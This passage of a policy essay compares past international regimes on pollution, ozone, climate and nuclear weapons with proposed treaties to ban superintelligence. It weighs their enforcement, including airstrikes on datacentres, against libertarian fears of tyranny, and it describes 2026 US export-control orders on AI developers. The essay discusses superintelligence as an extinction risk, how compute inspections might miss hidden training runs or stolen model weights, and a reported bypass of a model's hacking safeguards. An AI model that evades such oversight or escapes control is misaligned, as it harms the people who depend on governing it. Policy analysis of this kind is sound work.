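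The International Court of Justice addressed part of that question on 23 July 2025, in an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested. It unanimously concluded that countries have a duty to take serious care to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if they have not joined the climate treaties. That includes regulating private companies, as Canada had to regulate the smelter. A country that breaches the duty may have to stop, and to compensate victims who can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and their loss. The opinion is not binding, and many claims will probably fail because the victims cannot show such a link. A Bangladeshi farmer, for example, would have to work out what share of a flood each country had caused, whereas the damage in the Trail case came from one smelter.

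### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is meant to prevent nuclear war, which would kill people in the countries fighting it and spread fallout to others. The treaty allows the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 to keep their weapons for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and get access to civilian nuclear technology.

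In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised five of these as nuclear powers, and Israel probably had a bomb by then, so only India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined them since. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The treaty was only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. American promises of protection also made it less attractive to countries such as West Germany and Japan, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

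Members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check the declared amounts by weighing and sampling the material, and they also seal containers and install cameras. Inspectors can detect a missing fuel rod well this way, but the method works less well at large plants that handle plutonium in liquids and powders. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant processes 800 kilograms a year and its measurements are accurate only to within 1 percent, a bomb's worth could disappear within the measurement error.

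The worst failures of nuclear inspection happened where inspectors were not looking. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and the outside world learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, though countries may decline to sign it. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later did the same. The inspectors then lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

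Libertarians have disagreed about nuclear weapons too. Rothbard wanted every government to give them up. Doug Bandow of the Cato Institute suggested in *Let Them Make Nukes* (2016) that the United States might be better off if friendly countries such as Japan and South Korea built their own, because it could then stop risking its own cities to defend them. This is the argument for letting law-abiding people own guns, applied to countries. But each new arsenal adds to the chance of an accident or a mistaken launch, and people in other countries would share that risk without having consented to it.

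India had a different complaint, which many libertarians would recognise. It refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty sets one rule for the five countries that already had bombs and another for everybody else. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, exempting the five made agreement easier, but everyone else still faced the danger from their weapons.

### Why the results differ

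| | Trail | Ozone layer | Climate | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence when governments acted | damage to crops and timber | a strong theory and a measured hole | strong, but hard to trace to one source | two ruined cities |
| Who had to change | one company | a few dozen producers and their customers | nearly everyone | a few dozen states |
| Alternative | turn sulphur into acid and fertiliser | other chemicals | expensive until recently | allies and ordinary weapons |
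| Means of checking | sulphur recorders in the valley | air samples | fuel records and satellites | inspectors, seals and cameras |
| Result | no proven damage after 1937 | 99.5 percent phased out | emissions up by two thirds since 1990 | nine nuclear states |

The strength of the evidence only partly explains how quickly governments act on a harm. The evidence that people are warming the planet has long been stronger than the case against CFCs was in 1987, yet governments dealt with CFCs much faster. Like the evidence about CFCs in 1985, the evidence about AI combines a theory of disaster with some early signs of trouble. But the ozone hole was an early stage of the predicted harm, whereas the break-ins of 2026 may or may not be a step towards losing control of AI.

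The cost of the alternative explains much more. Cass Sunstein argues this in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) by comparing American estimates for CFCs with similar ones for the Kyoto agreement. Even if the United States had cut CFCs without other countries, it would have spent $21 billion and gained about $1.4 trillion. Kyoto would have cost it about $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. The United States therefore had good reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, but its self-interest favored leaving Kyoto to others.

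Superintelligence differs from both cases. No substitute would do everything its builders hope for, although narrower AI systems might deliver some of the benefits, such as new medicines. A government that expects to control superintelligence will therefore think a ban gives up enormous benefits, while a government that expects it to kill everyone will think a ban gives up nothing. They can't settle this disagreement by comparing prices, as they could with refrigerants. If Yudkowsky is right about national bans, a country acting alone against superintelligence would also achieve far less than one acting alone against CFCs could.

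The small number of actors is more encouraging for a treaty. Only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, can build the most advanced AI, and they depend on chips from a handful of factories. In this respect AI is much closer to CFCs than to coal. This may change, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Enriching uranium is still difficult after 80 years, but an AI system that needs a giant datacentre today might need only a small one in a few years.

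Inspectors could partly check compliance with limits on AI training. Large datacentres use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide, and inspectors could count chips much as they count fuel rods. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement on superintelligence that relies on such checks. But no air sample can detect a forbidden training run, and a chip looks the same from outside whether it is predicting the weather or training a dangerous model. An inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that an AI model has, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

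The precedents also had the advantage that they could survive failures. Illegal CFC production slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery, and North Korea's bomb made the world more dangerous but did not destroy it. An AI treaty with the same record could still prevent many separate disasters, such as cyberattacks. But if the first superintelligence would kill everyone, a treaty that failed to stop even one country, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has, would not be enough.

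## Whether a treaty with force behind it is worse than the danger

A treaty to stop every country from building superintelligence needs some way to deal with those that refuse. Someone can therefore agree that superintelligence is a matter for the whole world and still think the power needed to stop it would be the greater danger.

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the most detailed plan for such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades.

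### What the agreement would forbid

The draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Operations used in training | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
| fewer than 10^22 | nothing |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | a report in advance, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| more than 10^24 | a ban |
| more than 10^23, to train an existing model further | a ban |

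The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model, and Utah's failed bill would have applied only to models above a hundred times that limit. People could keep using existing models, but the researchers warned that governments would also have to control how people run AI once any model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. Developers have released far stronger models since November 2025, so a version written today might need to be stricter.

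The treaty would give each country 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, but only at declared sites where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. With 16 H100s, a run of 10^22 operations takes about a week and one of 10^24 takes two years, so a banned run on a cluster small enough to go unmonitored would be very slow. The limit covers every supercomputer, including those that forecast the weather. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

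The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods let people train an equally capable AI with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a week of computing on $500,000 worth of chips could match a training run that the agreement now bans. They concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but fear that without a ban, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

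*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar draft on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, would forbid people to teach or publish banned research and would let inspectors keep track of where former AI researchers live and work. Most libertarians would find this harder to accept than the rules on chips, since someone who publishes an algorithm has not touched anybody's person or property.

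The two drafts also distribute power differently. The one on the website has a council of 15 countries, ten of them elected, and any member country can block an amendment. The draft by Scher and colleagues begins with a council of two, the United States and China, which can amend the agreement on their own. That would make decisions much faster, but it would disadvantage every country left out.

### What happens to countries that refuse

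Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. That member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

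These limits on force are sensible, but it is unclear who would enforce them. The council would review an attack only after it had started, and all its members must agree on any decision. The United States could apparently then block a finding that its own airstrike was unjustified.

Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he applies this to North Korea, which may have around 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea built an unmonitored datacentre with stolen chips, he would want diplomats to explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the datacentre with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. He sees no reason to use a nuclear weapon, and he doubts that North Korea would reply with one, but he would accept that risk. He is blunt because vague threats have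 helped to start wars. One view is that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook polite British warnings for weakness.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the same website as the second draft, argues that few countries would need threatening, because a leader who understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence. It admits that a leader who expected a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of extinction might take the gamble. So members would be most likely to use force against governments that had considered the danger and thought it small, and that would see an airstrike as plain aggression. The website cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. That strike shows that a powerful state will act this way, but inspectors then lost track of much of Iran's enriched uranium, so it is poor evidence that bombing brings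 a programme under control.

### What could justify force against people who never signed

An engineer in a country that refused the treaty has not agreed to it, and even in the countries that signed, hardly anyone would have personally consented. A strict believer in consent could conclude that no world authority has a right to command anyone.

Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* that some force is legitimate without political authority. In a world without government, he wrote, everyone has a right to "be executioner of the law of nature", which means restraining and punishing people who violate others' rights. His evidence was how countries treat foreigners. A Native American visiting France had never consented to French law, yet everyone accepted that a French magistrate could punish him for a murder there. Locke concluded that the magistrate must be using a right that all people have.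 By the same reasoning, if building superintelligence is an attack on everyone, anyone may stop it, and a treaty merely organises the people who do.

Locke's argument supports much less than the draft agreement contains. It allows force against people who attack or threaten others. Under the draft, members would assume that anyone who trains AI above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, which puts the burden of proof on the accused. Locke also warned that people judge poorly in their own cases, and the United States and China would be judging their competitors.

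In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considered when one country may attack another first. Most people think it may do so if the other is about to attack, but not merely because the other is growing stronger and might attack one day. Nozick thought the difference was that a country only arming itself must still decide to do wrong, not that its attack is less probable. He imagined a country about to use a new device that would either conquer its neighbour or do nothing. He thought the neighbour may strike first even if the chance of conquest is fairly low, because once the device is in use, the harm needs no further decision by anyone.

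Superintelligence, as Yudkowsky describes it, is much like Nozick's device. Its builders may mean well, but once it exists, it could kill everyone without another decision from them. Nozick's distinction would therefore support force against the final training run if the danger were high enough, though he did not say how high that is. It gives much less support for force against a country that is collecting chips or training a model just over the limit, because that is closer to arming. The drafts set their limits low because nobody knows which run would be fatal. That is prudent, but it means using force against many projects that would have been harmless.

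Natural rights also don't depend on citizenship. Libertarians who believe in them must count a Kenyan's right not to be killed as fully as an American's, which strengthens the case for stopping an American company that endangers Kenyans. But a night guard at a North Korean datacentre has the same right. Rothbard objected to nuclear weapons because nobody can aim them only at the guilty. A conventional missile that hits an empty datacentre might pass his test, if he agreed that its builders were aggressors, but one that kills the guard would not.

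Someone who weighs consequences would also have to consider retaliation. Suppose a strike has a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, which is a million expected deaths. With eight billion people at risk, the strike saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. People who fear superintelligence as much as Yudkowsky does will think it lowers the chance by much more than that, while a government that considers the danger imaginary will count the million expected deaths and no lives saved.

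### Caplan's fear of a tyranny without end

The strongest libertarian argument against a world authority is that it might become a tyranny that nobody could escape or overthrow. Bryan Caplan makes it in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He begins by noting that the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China together killed more than 100 million civilians, and asks why such governments did not last longer.

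Germany's regime fell to foreign armies, while the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died and their successors were less willing to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Popular revolt did not cause these changes. Caplan points out that Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions of their people starved. He thinks their successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A dictatorship could cut itself off from such countries, but it would then fall behind them and might eventually become too weak to defend itself.

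A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because its officials would have no better country to compare it with and no rival to keep up with. New technology could also help it survive. Brain scans might expose secret doubters in the ruling party, and life-extending drugs might keep a dictator in office indefinitely.

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years, and then last 1,000 more, at 5 percent. He lowers that to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country remains. He admits these are guesses. On The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Ilya Somin recommends Caplan's chapter. Somin thinks the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 percent even after a world government had formed, but that a small chance of something so terrible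 is enough to make people hesitate. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, he adds that people harmed by a world government could not move away from it, so it would lack the check that Friedman valued in local government.

The drafts do not propose a world government and would leave the number of countries unchanged, but Caplan worries that an agency with a single task could grow into a world government. For example, he thinks a global environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of its members' economic policy. An agency that decides who may use large amounts of computing would have similar power over an economy that depends on AI.

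But he also concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is "the lesser evil". He doubts that such cases are common, because many problems once called intolerable turned out to be better than the cure. He was not very worried about AI either. In a post on Econlib (2008), he wrote that of all the catastrophes in the book, only nuclear war gave him pause. His argument therefore rests on both the danger of tyranny and the smallness of the other dangers, and someone could accept the first without the second.

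Whether a treaty does more harm than good depends heavily on how large the risk of extinction was without it. Suppose a treaty halves the risk of extinction from AI but raises the chance of lasting world tyranny from 5 percent to 7 percent. If the risk of extinction was 10 percent, the treaty cuts it by five percentage points and adds two points to the risk of tyranny, so it does more harm than good only if tyranny is more than two and a half times as bad as extinction. If the risk of extinction was 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters thought, the treaty cuts it by only 0.19 points and does more harm than good even if tyranny is only a tenth as bad as extinction.

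Scher and colleagues reply that tyranny is a greater danger without a treaty, because if a company builds a superintelligence that does obey its owners, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious answer, because an AI that watches everyone and never grows old would solve a dictator's problem with successors better than anything Caplan listed. Caplan dismissed a version of this possibility in a footnote because he thought modern communications would stop the first country to make such a breakthrough from keeping it to itself for long. He may be right if rivals are only months behind, but a few months' lead might be enough if AI were improving itself very quickly.

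### Powers that outlast their purpose

An authority can do harm without becoming totalitarian. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grows in each crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to fight Germany, and in 1933 President Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 as a wartime measure, and the police were still demanding them in 1950. The government abolished them in 1952, after a motorist refused to show his and a senior judge criticised such demands.

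The British case shows that emergency powers can end, but ending them took an independent court and voters. Neither would have much control over a council of two governments. The agreement has no expiry date and is meant to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous. A conference would review it every three years, but it would stay in force unless the United States and China both agreed to change it. An automatic expiry date would protect liberty better, but anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would know how long to wait.

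### Yudkowsky's answer from nuclear weapons

Yudkowsky argues that a ban on superintelligence could be enforced without a worldwide tyranny. In the 1940s and 1950s, he writes, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. Countries slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades without one, and most people had nothing to do with nuclear inspectors. He thinks the ban would affect ordinary life just as little, since very few people want to spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal datacentre.

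The nuclear record disproves the claim that such controls must lead to tyranny. It is weaker evidence that controls on AI would stay narrow, because Yudkowsky's reply holds only while a dangerous project costs billions. If better methods cut that to the price of a house, inspectors would have to watch many more people. The research ban, which restricts liberty more than any other part of the plan, is supposed to prevent this and so keep the other controls limited.

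### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, would rather reduce the damage that misuse of AI can do. In AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification:

- it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened
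- it burdens people other than those who would cause the harm
- it bypasses the normal process of making law

A ban on superintelligence clearly has the first feature. It has the second when the fear is that criminals will misuse AI, but not when the fear is that the developer's own system will kill people. It would not have the third if legislatures debated and ratified the ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that trying to stop the spread of AI is not worthwhile. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, AI has no physical bottleneck. The main techniques are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. To delay the spread by more than a few months, governments would need licences, limits on downloadable models and perhaps limits on where researchers may travel. They would then have to repeat this for the next powerful technology. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend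 investing in resilience instead, for example by fixing software faster so that a hacker with a powerful model finds less to attack. This would still cost taxpayers money, but it would restrict people's liberty far less.

Resilience is probably the better policy for harms that people can survive and learn from, such as cyberattacks. It is a much less convincing defence against an AI that can outthink the defenders. Scher and colleagues add that for some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, attacking may take fewer resources than defending. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse by people, so the two sides are partly discussing different dangers. A government could invest in resilience whichever side is right.

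### What governments did in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut all foreigners off from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone. The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that other companies' models could already do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed.

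The government lifted the order on 1 July, after Anthropic privately agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models. By then OpenAI was limiting its GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted. OpenAI did this under official pressure, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), and objected to making it the normal procedure.

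A June executive order promised a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The government reportedly completed it in early August but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks checking powerful models before release is reasonable, but warns that White House discretion could become a permanent system without any public say.

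The June order had all three of Narayanan and Kapoor's features. It was nothing like the predictable, avoidable force that Yudkowsky wants, because a company cannot obey a rule it has never seen. The order also supports Ball's fear that officials will take control of AI whether or not libertarians offer them a narrow rule. It affected customers all over the world but no foreign developer, and it could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work.

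Legislators have proposed a more open way to restrict AI. On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill that would ban superintelligence at home and require the government to seek an international ban. More than 70 parliamentarians have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it, according to *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* by Miotti, who runs ControlAI, the group campaigning for the bill. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced legislation with the same two aims. Neither proposal had become law by early December. British bills seldom pass without the government's support, and Sanders and Casar will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January.

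These proposals are more restrained than the June order, because anyone can read a bill and vote against the people who pass it. They also have a much shorter reach. A British ban would apply to Google DeepMind's laboratory in London, but Google could move the work to California. Miotti accepts that national bans are not enough, and wants a coalition of strong countries to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Miotti says this would not be a global regulator, but the difference might be small for a country outside the coalition.

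The talks between the United States and China have the widest reach but the least content. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Neither government has announced any limit on training. The two countries whose agreement matters most are willing to discuss the subject, but the talks don't yet show that either would accept inspectors.

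### What evidence would help to settle it

A trial of the inspections would be the most useful evidence. The United States and China could each open a few datacentres to the other's inspectors and have their own engineers try to hide forbidden training runs. The trial would show how often the inspectors found these runs and how much they learned about the owners' lawful business. Caplan's argument would be much weaker if inspectors could recognise large training runs without reading anyone's data and could leave smaller computers alone, and much stronger if they could succeed only by watching every programmer. Chips that can securely report how people use them would help, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these would take two to five years to develop.

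A test's false alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. Suppose one datacentre in 1,000 is hiding a forbidden run, and a test catches 90 percent of cheats but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest owners. About ten honest owners would come under suspicion for every cheat. That many false alarms would be tolerable if each led only to a second inspection, but not if it led to an airstrike.

Governments could also show whether they can keep a power over AI within limits. The United States has so far not published the criteria in its framework. It could publish them, let companies challenge its decisions in court and give the system an expiry date. If it then let the system lapse once the reason for it had gone, libertarians would have some evidence that a larger authority might do the same.
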